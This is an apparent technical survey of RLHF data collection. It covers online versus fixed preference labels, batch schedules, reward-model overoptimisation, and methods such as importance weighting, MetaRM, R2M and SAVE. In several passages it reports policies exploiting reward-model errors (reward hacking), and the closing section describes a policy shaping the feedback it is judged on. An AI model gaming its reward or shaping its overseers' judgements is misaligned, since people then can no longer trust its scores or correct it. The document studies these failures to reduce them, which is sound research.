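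The method used by Asghari and colleagues needs a reward model that can give several plausible scores to the same response. They attach 100 small networks to one shared language model, and each network produces its own score. Each network has a random part that never changes and a part that learns from the labels. Learning brings the 100 scores closer together where there is plenty of data, while the random parts keep them apart where there is little. The small networks increase the size of the reward model by less than 5%.

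For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 networks predicts the probability that one response in a pair will beat the other. The procedure sends the labeller the pair whose predictions have the highest variance across the networks.

The networks' average prediction for a pair can be 50% for two reasons. If all 100 networks predict 50%, they rate the responses as equally good, the variance is zero, and a label would probably teach the reward model little. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the variance is 0.16, and a label would help show which half is right.

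One of the team's prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", so choosing between them would show which reading the labeller thought was correct.

Earlier attempts to choose comparisons by uncertainty had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues used the variance among three reward models to choose clips, and in some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit and went back to random selection. The newer method may work better because it uses 100 estimates instead of three. Random selection may also waste more labels with language models, which often write several versions of the same answer.

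Choosing informative pairs can help even if the policy never changes. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, kept the language model fixed and updated only the reward model as labels arrived. Their best method reached high performance with far fewer labels than methods that did not use uncertainty to explore. It used double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward functions at random and compares the response that each one scores highest.

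A developer can apply a similar idea to a dataset whose responses are fixed. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labelled the comparisons and people relabelled a selected few. On Bai and colleagues' public dataset, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate, and human labels on 6% of the data raised this to 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, human labels on 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Relabelling adds no new responses, so it cannot fix a dataset that lacks the kind of response the policy will later write.

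### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues predict that a million labels collected with the information-directed procedure would be worth a billion offline labels. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rates of both procedures with the formula

win rate after n labels = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where a is the number of labels at which the policy draws level with the starting policy, and b sets how quickly its losses shrink after that. The formula has separate values of a and b for each procedure.

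The prediction depends heavily on the ratio between the two values of b. From 20,000 labels to a million is a 50-fold increase. For the offline equivalent to grow 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed procedure as for the offline one. If it were only 1.5 times as large, a million labels would match about 70 million offline labels, a gain of about 70 times. If the two values were equal, the gain would stay at ten times. A small error in the fitted curves could therefore change the predicted gain by a large factor.

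The formula also assumes that both procedures would eventually win every comparison. Offline training could level off below the online result, however many labels it used, if the reward model is misspecified or the starting policy never writes certain kinds of response. Online training could also level off, perhaps because a 9-billion-parameter model cannot write better answers. The experiment stopped at 200,000 offline labels, 1/5,000 of a billion, so it provides no direct evidence about either limit.

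Even the measured tenfold saving might not carry over to people, who are less consistent than a gold reward model. The gold reward model also judged the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's quirks would have appeared to improve. In the 2019 summarisation experiment, human labellers trained and judged the policies, and they rewarded copying. A better test would have one group of people provide the labels and another judge the results.

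### When fixed responses did as well

The responses in an online dataset are closer to what the current policy writes, and they are usually better than the starting policy's responses. Comparisons like Bai and colleagues' change both similarity and quality at once. Several studies of DPO help separate the two effects by taking the fixed responses from a different model. These studies show when a policy learns more from its own responses, though they don't test fresh human labels.

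*InCo-DPO* (2025) compared training Mistral-Base, a model without instruction tuning, on pairs of its own responses with training it on pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model. A reward model scored all the responses. The stronger model's pairs gave a significantly higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. But for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which already had instruction tuning, training on the models' own responses worked better.

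*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports a similar split. Llama-3 learned more from its own responses in every setting, while Phi-2, a smaller and older model, learned more from other models' responses. Zephyr did better with other models' responses at first and with its own later. The paper suggests that a model first needs examples of good behaviour that it rarely produces itself, and that once it can produce that behaviour, it benefits more from comparisons among its own responses.

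The benefit also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that a model's own responses helped most in maths and programming, where answers are right or wrong. Responses from other models helped more with creative writing and personal recommendations, where people may disagree. A mixture of the two worked better than either alone.

Together, these results suggest that a fixed dataset can do well if it includes responses better than the starting policy's. Such a dataset might also help a reward model, because it would cover some of the responses that the policy will write later. Building one this way requires a stronger model, which a developer training the most capable model available does not have.

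Changing the training method may also reduce the need for fresh responses. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions. With standard methods, policies trained on their own responses had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as policies trained on fixed responses. The researchers then regularly updated the reference model, the earlier copy of the policy that training uses for comparison, and limited the influence of words whose probabilities differed too much from the reference model's. With these changes, the same fixed data worked as well as fresh responses.

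Liu and colleagues say that this works only if the fixed responses are already fairly likely under the model when training starts, and that it doesn't make up for poor data. Their result is also about how a policy learns from responses that have already been judged, not how well a reward model judges new ones.

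## How often should labels be collected, and which old data kept?

Developers can collect labels once, after every policy update, or on many schedules in between. Asghari and colleagues updated their models after every 64 labels, Bai and colleagues about once a week, and Meta's character team about once a month. A developer who collects labels more than once also has to decide whether to keep the old ones, since they describe responses the policy may no longer write.

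### Why laboratories moved to batches

The OpenAI team behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* came close to collecting labels continuously. Their policy wrote 2 million responses during training, and before response n the system needed at least

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number collected before training and N is the final total. If labels ran short, training paused. The formula puts most of the labelling early: half of the new labels arrive in the first 29% of training, and three quarters in the first half. The team fitted the reward model once before training and 19 more times at equal steps in the label count, so the refits came closest together at the start. Each fit began again from the original language model and used all the labels so far.

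The team found online data collection hard to run. Labelling, reward model training and policy training formed one system, so a bug in any part broke all of it, and the researchers often had to switch to a fixed dataset and back to find the fault. Quality control was even harder. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, tested them with questions that trusted labellers had already answered. These questions used the original model's responses, so they became less like the real ones as the policy changed. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that worker's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. Labellers and researchers chose the same summary out of four only about 40% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

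An earlier version of the project asked labellers to rate responses from 1 to 10. The ratings drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the policy's new responses, so an old 7 and a new 7 could mean different things. Comparisons are easier to combine across rounds because the labeller sees both responses at once.

The team recommended collecting labels in batches rather than continuously, and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. They cited Li and colleagues (2016), who found that batched and continuous collection worked about equally well in a simulated dialogue task.

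OpenAI's next summarisation project followed this plan. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) call their setting offline, but they alternated between sending large batches to labellers and retraining on all the labels so far, which is iterated RLHF. Their four generations of reward models used about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons. Even in the last set, only about 23% of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The others used only summaries from human writers, models trained by imitation, and best-of-n sampling. But the last batch included about 4,000 pairs from a policy 9 nats from its starting point and another 4,000 from one 19 nats away. The two final policies finished 14 and 18 nats away, so the reward model had at least some training data from that far out.

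The slower pace left time to train the labellers, who agreed with the researchers on 77% of one set of pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. To detect any change in the labellers' standards, Stiennon and colleagues had them compare the imitation-trained model's summaries with human-written ones in most batches. Their preference stayed roughly constant, which supports keeping the old labels.

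Meta collected labels in weekly batches for its 2023 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the developers kept the reward model accurate by collecting comparisons of the latest model's responses before each new round of training. They gathered 1.4 million comparisons and released five versions internally. Labellers often compared the newest version with the one before, so each batch also showed whether the policy had got worse.

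More recent accounts also describe labels collected in batches, such as Lambert's weekly deliveries over six weeks and the monthly rounds for Meta's characters. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi write in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that industry has widely adopted iterated RLHF, but the works they cite as support are from 2019 to 2022.

### Choosing which policies to compare

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes this practice mathematically. The developer starts with a dataset, which may be empty, and then runs T rounds. In each round, two policies answer the same m prompts, people compare each pair of answers, and the developer adds the m new comparisons to the dataset.

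One policy, the main agent, exploits what the data already shows by maximising the fitted reward minus the KL penalty. The other, the enhancer, explores. If the initial dataset already covers good responses, the starting policy can serve as the enhancer. Otherwise, the enhancer should differ from the main agent in whatever way the data has measured least, within the limit

β × KL(enhancer ‖ main agent) ≤ uncertainty about their difference in reward

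The limit keeps the enhancer from moving further from the main agent than the expected information justifies. In the three-length example, if the data compares only lengths 1 and 2 and the main agent writes a response of length 2, an enhancer that writes one of length 3 would supply the missing comparison between lengths 2 and 3.

For a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, Xiong and colleagues prove that at least one main agent in the sequence comes within ε of the best policy. The required batch size grows as d/ε², and the number of rounds grows roughly as d × log d. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many labels per round but no more rounds. Ignoring constants, the theory requires about 9,000 rounds for 1,000 features, far more than any laboratory runs. It also assumes that the features can express the true reward. The developer still needs a validation set to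 find the good policy.

A neural network's uncertainty has no exact formula, so developers use substitutes for the enhancer. They might take the best of several responses from the main agent, use a copy of that agent from a different stage of training, or change how randomly it samples words.

Xiong and colleagues tested the approach on a 3-billion-parameter model, with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model supplying the labels. They trained one policy by DPO on 77,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses, and it reached a gold score of 2.15. A second policy, trained on 25,000 of these comparisons and 52,000 new ones collected over three rounds, reached 2.67. They trained a third without new gold labels, by fitting a reward model to the fixed data and using it to choose among newly written responses in several steps. It reached 2.59, which is about 85% of the improvement achieved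 with fresh labels. The difference between the second and third policies was larger when GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts. Against the DPO baseline, the policy with fresh labels scored 65% and the one without scored 57%.

### Four rounds with different data

Wolf and colleagues tested what a developer should carry over from one round to the next. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs. They then fitted a new proxy reward model, starting from the same base model each time, and trained the policy on the proxy's scores for 6,000 steps.

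The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 million or 160 million. The team ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. They scored the policies on 2,000 other instructions. The KL penalty was very weak, with β = 0.0001, and some policies moved more than 200 nats from their starting point.

The team compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data:

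- all the comparisons so far, or 4,000 by the fourth round
- only the newest 1,000
- a sample from all rounds, with the total kept at 1,000

After one round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high KL divergence with all three kinds of data. Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The constant-size sample did only slightly better than the newest batch alone.

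Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth. Average scores also understated the error. When Wolf and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions, these moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round.

Keeping old reward models instead of old data worked less well. The team tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, using the lowest of their scores, and averaging their parameters. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging scores or parameters did about as well as using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score came close to pooling the data, but both methods require running every reward model on every response.

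### Restarting the policy

The developer must also choose where each round of policy training begins. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the supervised policy each time. This discards the previous round's training, but also any bad behavior the policy learned from the old reward model.

Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then their responses had become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to reward. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters produced steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly still did not recover.

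Restarting does not guarantee that the rounds converge. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy, which violates a condition of Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem.

Old responses can be useful for training the policy as well as the reward model. Meta trained the early Llama 2 versions on the responses that its reward models scored highest. Up to the third version, it used only responses from the previous version, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. *Llama 2* reports that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed such problems, but gives no figures.

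### Fresh labels or more labels?

Pooling did best in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but it also gave the reward model four times as much data as the alternatives did. Two comparisons help separate the effects of freshness and quantity.

The first-round reward model and the fourth-round model fitted to only the newest batch both had 1,000 comparisons, and both trained a policy that began from the same point. They differed mainly in which policy had written the responses. The newer responses prevented the collapse, so freshness must have helped. The pooled data and the constant-size sample contained the same mixture of rounds, so the advantage of pooling came from having more data.

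The experiment did not include a reward model fitted to 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses. All the four-round methods collected 4,000 labels, even those that discarded most of them, while the one-round baseline collected only 1,000. A larger fixed dataset might also have prevented some of the collapse. The number of comparisons may have mattered unusually much at this scale, because pooling took the total past the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found. A developer with 50,000 comparisons might gain much less from adding another 50,000 of the same kind.

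Pooling has another advantage when the policy restarts each time. The policy first writes responses like those in the first batch, then moves away from them as it trains. A reward model fitted only to the newest batch may score the later responses well, but that batch has no data on the early ones. Pooling, or follow-the-leader, also steadied w in the three-length example.

Old data does harm when the reward model cannot fit both it and the new data. Suppose eleven equal batches compare lengths 1 and 2, and a twelfth compares lengths 2 and 3. Without a squared term, the pooled fit gives w = 0.81, so the reward model still prefers length 3 to length 2, even though the labels in the twelfth batch favour length 2. Adding the squared term lets it fit all twelve batches. Old labels can also mislead a flexible model if the guidelines or the labellers have changed.

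A developer can check for such harm by fitting the reward model with and without the old data and measuring each version's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the newest batch. Meta kept about 1.5 million public comparisons, most of which did not involve Llama 2's responses, because its experiments showed no loss from including them.

### Spending 60,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 60,000 labels, and labellers produce 5,000 a week. Each round takes one more week to check the labels, refit the reward model and retrain the policy from its starting point. The developer holds out 1,000 labels from each batch for testing, as Meta did, and pools the rest.

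| Rounds | Labels per round | Training labels by the last round | Comparisons processed in all fits | Policy training runs | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 59,000 | 59,000 | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 57,000 | 114,000 | 3 | 15 |
| 12 | 5,000 | 48,000 | 312,000 | 12 | 24 |

Collecting all the labels in one round is simplest and gives the first reward model the most data, but every label then judges outputs from the starting policy. If the reward model overrates a behavior that appears only in later policies, no label will correct it. This may not matter for a task like the cheerful-text task, where 5,000 labels were enough.

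Three rounds take two more weeks and two more policy runs than one round, and they give the developer two chances to find and correct such errors. Twelve rounds give eleven chances, but the testing alone uses a fifth of the labels. Holding out only 250 per batch would save most of those labels but would double the standard error of each accuracy estimate, from about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. The developer could also save about eleven weeks by collecting each batch while the policy trains, but the labels would then cover outputs from a policy one round out of date.

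The logarithmic estimate from Gao and colleagues' formula implies that going from one round to three brings 44% of the benefit of going from one to twelve. The estimate overstates the benefit of twelve rounds because it treats every reward model as equally good, when the first of the twelve is trained on only 4,000 comparisons. Three rounds therefore seems a sensible default for this budget. Wolf and colleagues' gains also levelled off at three rounds, though their models and batches were much smaller.

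The batches need not be equal in size. Comparisons tend to get harder as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues report that the best labellers agreed with researchers on about 85% of the easiest pairs, while the weakest labellers agreed on about 65% of the hardest, which were pairs from a single trained policy. If each labeller picks the better response 65% of the time, a majority vote needs eleven labellers to be as reliable as one who is right 85% of the time. This is a reason to save labels for later rounds, contrary to OpenAI's 2019 schedule.

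The developer can also decide when to collect the next batch of labels based on how well the reward model predicts the latest one. If it predicts the new labels almost as well as the old ones, the policy's outputs are probably still similar to those already labeled, and collecting more immediately would add little. If accuracy drops sharply, the next batch should come sooner.

### Asking before a policy gets there

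In all these schedules, people judge responses that a policy has already written. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) instead presents a method, ReQueST, that collects labels on behaviour no agent has yet produced. ReQueST first learns how an environment works from random actions. It then constructs hypothetical clips, and the user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral. An agent trains on the resulting reward model only once the user is satisfied with that model.

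ReQueST constructs four kinds of clips:

- clips on which several reward models disagree most
- clips that the current reward model scores highest
- clips that it scores lowest
- clips that differ most from those already labelled

Labeling the highest-scoring clips provides much of the benefit of online labels, because these clips show what an agent would learn from the current reward model. If a clip is bad, the user can correct its score before any agent acts on it.

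In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started near the goal during training and near the trap during testing. With ReQueST, the reward model detected every unsafe position, and the agent never entered one. Reward models trained on an agent's real behaviour detected none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that real behaviour during training would rarely reach the trap, which makes the difference unusually large. ReQueST also did better in a car racing game, where training and test conditions were the same.

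The clips have to be informative but also realistic enough for a person to judge. ReQueST uses a constant λ to set how strongly it favours clips that could really happen. The navigation task needed λ = 0, since realistic clips would not have reached the trap, while the racing game worked best when every clip was physically possible. The users in these experiments were programs that knew the true reward, so they could label even bizarre clips correctly, which people might not be able to do.

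For language models, best-of-n sampling is a simple way to look ahead, because it shows, without training a policy, some of the text that a reward model scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels on the highest-scoring of up to 512 summaries. But best-of-n sampling can only select from what the starting policy already writes. Looking further ahead would mean searching for unlikely text that scores highly, which is close to training a policy against the reward model.

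## Can a fixed dataset be corrected without new human labels?

A developer who has spent the labelling budget still has the old comparisons and the current policy, which can generate as many new responses as compute allows. Several methods use these to adapt the reward model to the current policy. Importance weighting keeps the old labels but changes how much each comparison counts. Other methods generate labels automatically or use the new responses without labels.

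### Reweighting old comparisons

Importance weighting estimates the loss on the current policy's responses from comparisons of the starting policy's responses. The probability of a comparison is the product of the probabilities of the prompt, of each response and of the label. If the prompts and the labellers stay the same, their probabilities cancel when the developer divides the new probability by the old one, which leaves

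weight = [π_t(A) / π₀(A)] × [π_t(B) / π₀(B)]

π₀ and π_t are the probabilities that the starting policy and the current policy give to a response. Multiplying each old comparison's loss by its weight makes the average loss match, in expectation, the loss on fresh comparisons. The developer needs to know which model wrote the old responses to compute π₀.

In the three-length example, suppose that the starting policy writes lengths 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and that the current policy has shifted to 10%, 45% and 45%. Comparisons between lengths 2 and 3 get a weight of 4.5, those between lengths 1 and 2 get 0.22, and those between lengths 1 and 3 get 1. Weighting changes the fitted w from 0.35 to −0.35, the value that unlimited fresh comparisons would give, although no value of w can rank length 2 highest. If the starting policy had never written length 3, there would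 have been no comparisons involving that length to reweight.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on how far the weighted fit can fall short of the best reward model in the class, measured on the current policy's responses. With probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss ≤ W × [4 × complexity + C × √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)]

where N is the number of comparisons, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison and W is the largest weight. The complexity term measures how well the model class can fit random labels, and it shrinks as N grows. With W = 1, this is the ordinary bound for data without distribution shift. A larger W multiplies the whole bound, so if both terms fall as 1/√N, keeping the same guarantee takes W² times as many comparisons.

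### How large the weights get

For text, the weight W can be enormous because it is the product of one ratio for every token in both responses. If each response has 100 tokens and the current policy makes every token 5% more likely, W is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If the policy makes every token 5% less likely, W is about 1/28,500. A comparison in the first case therefore counts roughly 500 million times as much as one in the second.

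Ackermann and colleagues used 278,496 comparisons. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the loss on one comparison is at most about 2.1 nats. At 95% confidence, the last term of the bound is then about 0.01 nats without weights, but about 190 nats with W = 17,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. The fit also becomes erratic because a few comparisons dominate it. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the full dataset carries about as much information as 34 equally weighted comparisons.

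Ackermann and colleagues therefore made the weights much more equal. Writing r for the original weight, they used

(r / (0.9 + 0.1 × r))^0.001

The exponent alone would turn 17,000 into about 1.01. According to the paper's appendix, the experiments on language models applied the exponent to the fraction above, which cannot exceed 10. The final weight therefore never exceeds about 1.002. Even a pair that has become 10⁴³ times less likely keeps about 90% of its influence.

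The appendix describes the exponent as roughly taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios for responses of 106 tokens. Two such responses have 212 tokens, so a geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.005, five times the one used. With weights this close to 1, the proof that weighting converges to the best fit for the current policy no longer applies. In the length example, the same formula leaves w at 0.35.

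### What improved the policies

The full method worked well despite the nearly equal weights. It alternates between refitting the reward model on the old comparisons and training the policy on 100,000 samples. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the comparisons and evaluated the final policies against reference responses.

| Policy and task | Ordinary RLHF | Two stages | Three stages |
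|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others show one run each. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B probably overstates the benefit, because ordinary RLHF did unusually badly there, 17.5 points below DPO. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge, three stages raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. The refits added only about 19% to the total running time.

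Each new stage also brings two other changes. The KL penalty now measures distance from the latest policy instead of the starting policy, and the network that predicts average scores during reinforcement learning starts afresh. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately on Pythia 1B, with one seed:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 59.6% |
| Score-predicting network reset | 60.0% |
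| KL reference changed | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained in two stages. The remaining 1.1 points can't be distinguished from chance, because results in the main experiment varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.9 points. Part of that variation came from using a different starting model and dataset for each seed. Moving the KL reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, and weakening the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF also helped, though less than the full method.

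The full method's advantage over the KL change alone grows to 4.2 points with three stages. Refitting the reward model may explain this advantage even if the weights have no effect. Two networks fitted to the same comparisons in different random orders make somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has started to exploit one reward model's mistakes loses some of the benefit when the developer replaces that model. Refitting with all weights equal to 1 would test this explanation, but the ablation doesn't include that run.

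Tests of other exponents give little sign that the weights matter. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% after two stages, with no clear trend. More frequent refits made the results worse, although in theory they should have helped. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this happened because the score-predicting network was inaccurate after each reset.

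The language experiments support the full training recipe but provide almost no evidence for the weighting itself. Better evidence comes from a small demonstration that used the original weights, in which each "response" is a point on a plane and the reward model has only four hidden units. The refitted reward models became more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary training stalled. So importance weighting can work when the model is misspecified and the old data still covers the new policy's behaviour.

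Researchers have also applied importance weighting to DPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to counter overoptimisation. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses it when deployment conditions differ from those in the training data.

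### Labels from the most common answer

Reweighting can only use responses that already have labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) instead adds automatic labels, called pseudo-labels, for the current policy's responses. The policy generates ten responses to each instruction, and a small language model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half the responses, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response, and a random member of another group becomes the rejected one. The developer then refits the reward model on the human and automatic labels together and retrains the policy from its starting point.

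The method assumes that the answer a policy gives most often is probably the best. This is reasonable for a question such as why the sky is blue, but less so for creative requests, which the method usually skips because the ten responses rarely agree. The assumption also fails if training has already taught the policy a bad habit, since most responses may then share it.

The pseudo-labels agreed with a simulated human annotator 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the existing reward model's rankings of two responses. The preferred responses were longer, averaging 510 characters against 449, so the labels may have reinforced a preference for length. In human evaluations against an older OpenAI model, the win rate rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. With 805 test instructions, sampling error on each figure is nearly 2 points, and the 55.1% came from an earlier study. When Ackermann and colleagues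 reimplemented the method, it did worse than ordinary RLHF in three of four settings.

Lang and colleagues also tried a version without pseudo-labels, which trains the reward model to retain what two responses to the same instruction have in common. This version reached 56.5% in the human evaluation. A reward model has to detect differences in quality between such responses, and this training could teach it to ignore some of those differences.

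### Widening the gaps between scores

As training continues, a reward model often gives nearly the same score to different responses from the current policy. Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, treat this as a loss of discrimination and try to reverse it. Their method, MetaRM, repeats four steps:

1. Score several responses from the current policy to the same prompt.
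2. Temporarily change the reward model's parameters to widen the gaps between those scores.
3. Compute the loss on old human comparisons with the changed parameters, and find the direction that would reduce it.
4. Return to the original parameters and move them in that direction.

To a first approximation, this favours parameters for which learning from the old comparisons also separates the scores of the new responses. But the second step uses only the size of each gap, so it rewards widening a gap equally in either direction, even if the preference is wrong. If w = 1 in the length example, the temporary step raises w and strengthens the mistaken preference for length 3 over length 2. Old comparisons between lengths 1 and 2 cannot reveal the mistake. The scores may also have been close because the responses were about equally good.

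Human evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting policy more often over the first few rounds. On helpfulness, its win rate rose from 44% in the first round to 65% in the second and 69% in the third, then fell to 65% in the fourth. The policy from the best round also won 67% of the time against ordinary RLHF, lost 5% and tied the rest. However, choosing the best round favours the new method, and each comparison used only 100 prompts. The reward model's accuracy on the original validation data stayed about the same, so the procedure did little harm there, but this does not show whether the model ranked new responses correctly. An ordinary reward model refitted in every round would be a fairer baseline.

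### Reading the policy's internal states

A reward model normally takes only the text of a response as input. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy's last layer computes while processing that text. R2M keeps most of the reward model frozen and, after each policy update, trains only the scoring layer and a small component that reads the hidden states.

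R2M takes the labels for this training from its own scores, treating the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. A second loss term spreads the scores further apart. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating the scoring layer without hidden states gave a win rate of 31.0%.

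Hidden states from the policy could plausibly help. Huang and colleagues found that, in its deeper layers, responses with the same preference label had more similar states than responses with different labels. The states therefore carry information related to preferences, although the policy learned it from earlier training rather than from new judgements. Replacing the states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, but noise could harm any reward model. Comparing them with hidden states from the frozen starting policy would show whether it matters that they come from the current policy.

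The reward model's accuracy on the standard UltraFeedback test set rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%, a large gain without new labels. However, the test set's labels came from AI, and its responses did not come from the current policy. R2M can also give the same text a different score after the policy changes, which makes scores from different points in training harder to compare.

### Comparing each response with a predicted average

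*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that also trains the reward model on its own scores but chooses its examples more carefully. A second output of the reward model predicts, from the prompt alone, the average score of the current policy's responses. SAVE treats responses that score above this average as good and those below it as bad. It leaves out responses near the average early in training and gradually includes them later. SAVE then trains the reward model to widen the gap between the two groups' scores, and trains the policy on the new scores.

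SAVE raised average accuracy across six reward-model benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% when it followed a 4-billion-parameter policy as the policy changed. With the policy frozen, SAVE reached 76.5%, and more training on a fixed preference dataset reached 76.4%. Following the changing policy therefore added about 0.8 points in this experiment, and only 0.3 with a weaker policy.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as R2M does, reached only 76.1% accuracy without hidden states. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule forces the scores apart even when both responses are correct, so the reward model may learn irrelevant differences in style. Using the actual average of each group instead of the predicted one cut accuracy to 68.6%, which is surprising because the prediction is trained to match that average. A likely reason is that SAVE skips a prompt when all its responses fall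 on the same side of the prediction, which can't happen with the actual average because every group has responses above and below it.

A new policy trained with the improved reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7% with the original reward model. Wang and colleagues also tested R2M and found a smaller gain, to 52.0%. With a weaker policy, R2M slightly raised the length-adjusted win rate but lowered the unadjusted rate from 24.4% to 21.1%. All these evaluations used an AI judge.

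A reward model can become more consistent by training on its own scores, which helps if the scores are usually right. This training cannot correct an error that affects all the scores in the same way. If w = 1 and the policy writes responses of lengths 2 and 3, both R2M's and SAVE's labelling rules mark the longer one as better, although people prefer the shorter one 73% of the time. Raising w from 1 to 2 would increase the loss on human comparisons from 1.04 to 1.59 nats.

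| Method | What it takes from the current policy | What decides which response is better |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Probabilities of the old responses | Old human labels |
| Reward Learning on Policy | New responses | The most common meaning, for the added pairs |
| MetaRM | New responses | Old human labels |
| R2M | New responses and hidden states | The reward model's own scores |
| SAVE | New responses | The reward model's own scores |

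### Limiting the damage from wrong scores

Other methods leave the reward model's errors in place and try to keep the policy from exploiting them. The KL penalty does this by keeping the policy near the responses in the data, but it adds no information about which responses people prefer.

An ensemble uses several reward models, usually trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The developer can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the scores differ. Ackermann and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles improved the trained policy, including one with the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" in its title. Differences between the scores show where the data doesn't determine the correct score, but they don't provide that score.

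In the length example with the squared term, three reward models that fit the comparisons between lengths 1 and 2 equally well might all score length 1 at 0 and length 2 at 1, but score length 3 at 0, 2 and 2.6. The average for length 3 is about 1.5, so a policy trained on the average would choose length 3. A policy trained on the lowest score for each length would choose length 2, which is correct, because one model scores length 3 at 0. Taking the lowest score is a simple form of the pessimism described earlier and has the same limitation.

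Without the squared term, all three reward models would learn w = 1 and rank length 3 above length 2, so the ensemble would show no uncertainty, however many members it had.

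## What goes wrong when the model shapes its own feedback?

New human judgements can correct a mistake that every member of an ensemble shares. When people see responses of lengths 2 and 3 together, most choose the shorter one, whatever the reward models predict. This works only if people see such pairs and judge them reliably, but under the online objective the policy influences both. It writes the responses that people compare and affects which ones get a rating. Over time it may also change what people expect or like. The reward model's loss can then fall because the feedback has become easier to predict, even though the model's scores are no more accurate.

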